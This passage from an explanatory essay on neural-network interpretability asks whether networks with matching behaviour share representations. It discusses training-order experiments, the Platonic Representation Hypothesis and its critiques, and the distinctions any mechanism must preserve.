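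However, the hidden layer must keep the information that the task requires, and conditions beyond correct output can restrict it further. Braun and colleagues prove that resistance to noise in the weights forces a linear network's representation to follow the structure of the task, while good results on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. If the two numbers in the addition example are independent and vary equally, the network most resistant to weight noise keeps only a scaled version of their sum. Training methods that favour small weights, such as weight decay, tend to have a similar effect. Trained networks may therefore vary much less than the set of all possible ones.

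The order of training can also leave lasting internal differences. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same pictures of all ten digits in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their internal representations remained measurably different. In a longer run with five pairs, the difference showed no sign of disappearing after 50,000 further updates.

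This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers. At the end of the longer run, each network got about 1.6% of the test pictures wrong, yet the two disagreed on 2.9% of them. They can rarely have got the same pictures wrong, so comparing their individual answers would have distinguished them. Mutlu also found that new classifiers trained on the two sets of activations did almost equally well when they had enough examples, so both networks had kept the information about which digit was which.

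### Whether more tasks leave fewer options

The skull networks are tiny, and each learned a single image. Gradient descent also used every pixel of that image in training, so the trained skull doesn't demonstrate success on new inputs, which is the starting point of the argument from finite weights. If both networks had been trained on only the left half, one that had learned the symmetry could have drawn the right half, but a fractured one could not. The experiment shows that perfect output on a fixed set of inputs doesn't guarantee reusable parts, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that succeeds on a vast range of new inputs.

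Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw trillions of skulls. It might learn that all of them are symmetric, or it might only acquire more patches. They also distinguish good organization from compression. The shortest network that draws one skull with a closed mouth doesn't need a separate control for the mouth, but that control becomes useful when a network must draw many skulls with open and closed mouths. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), some networks learn simple structures that apply across their whole domain, including the networks that learned modular addition.

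In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that this kind of pressure makes large models more alike. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that models trained on a wider range of tasks should also match recordings of brain activity better. If the hypothesis is right, it matters less that many mechanisms could perform one small task, because few of them would also work for thousands of other tasks.

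The tests so far give the Platonic Representation Hypothesis only partial support. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity give inflated scores to large models. When a model represents each input with many numbers and researchers compare only a few inputs, even unrelated representations look somewhat alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best match by chance is higher for the deeper models.

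Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs corresponded in the two models and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards the same overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the same inputs still tended to be nearest neighbours in different models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangements converge remains an open question.

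Some similarity between models also has little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports that models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. Training therefore reduced a similarity that came from the models' shared design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. Shared statistics of the training text explain this result better than a shared deep grasp of meaning.

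Similar representations don't establish that two networks share a mechanism. Braun and colleagues show that networks computing different functions can have matching hidden-layer representations, because the weights after those layers can differ. The evidence makes it plausible that training on many tasks narrows the range of possible representations, particularly in which things they represent as similar, but it doesn't show that only one remains.

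### What every mechanism must share

Whatever mechanism a network uses, it must represent inputs differently if they require different outputs. In a layered network where everything passes through a certain layer, two inputs that produce the same values at that layer produce the same output. When a network adds 3 and 5, that layer can hold (3, 5), (8, 5) or just 8, but it can't hold values that don't determine the answer 8. The same constraint applies to a recurrent network at every step, so computing parity requires at least two states, however many units encode them.

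Such a layer or state meets both conditions for a representation, because the output depends on it and on nothing else. We can establish this much from behaviour alone if we know where the network's bottlenecks are. This is harder in transformers, because attention lets later steps bypass what the model computed at any one position.

The requirement covers only distinctions that affect the output. Both skull networks must distinguish a pixel inside an eye socket from one on the cheekbone if the colours differ, but neither has to represent symmetry, the most obvious regularity in the picture. The requirement also does not determine how many units carry a distinction, what else those units do, or whether the network makes the distinction once or separately in many places.
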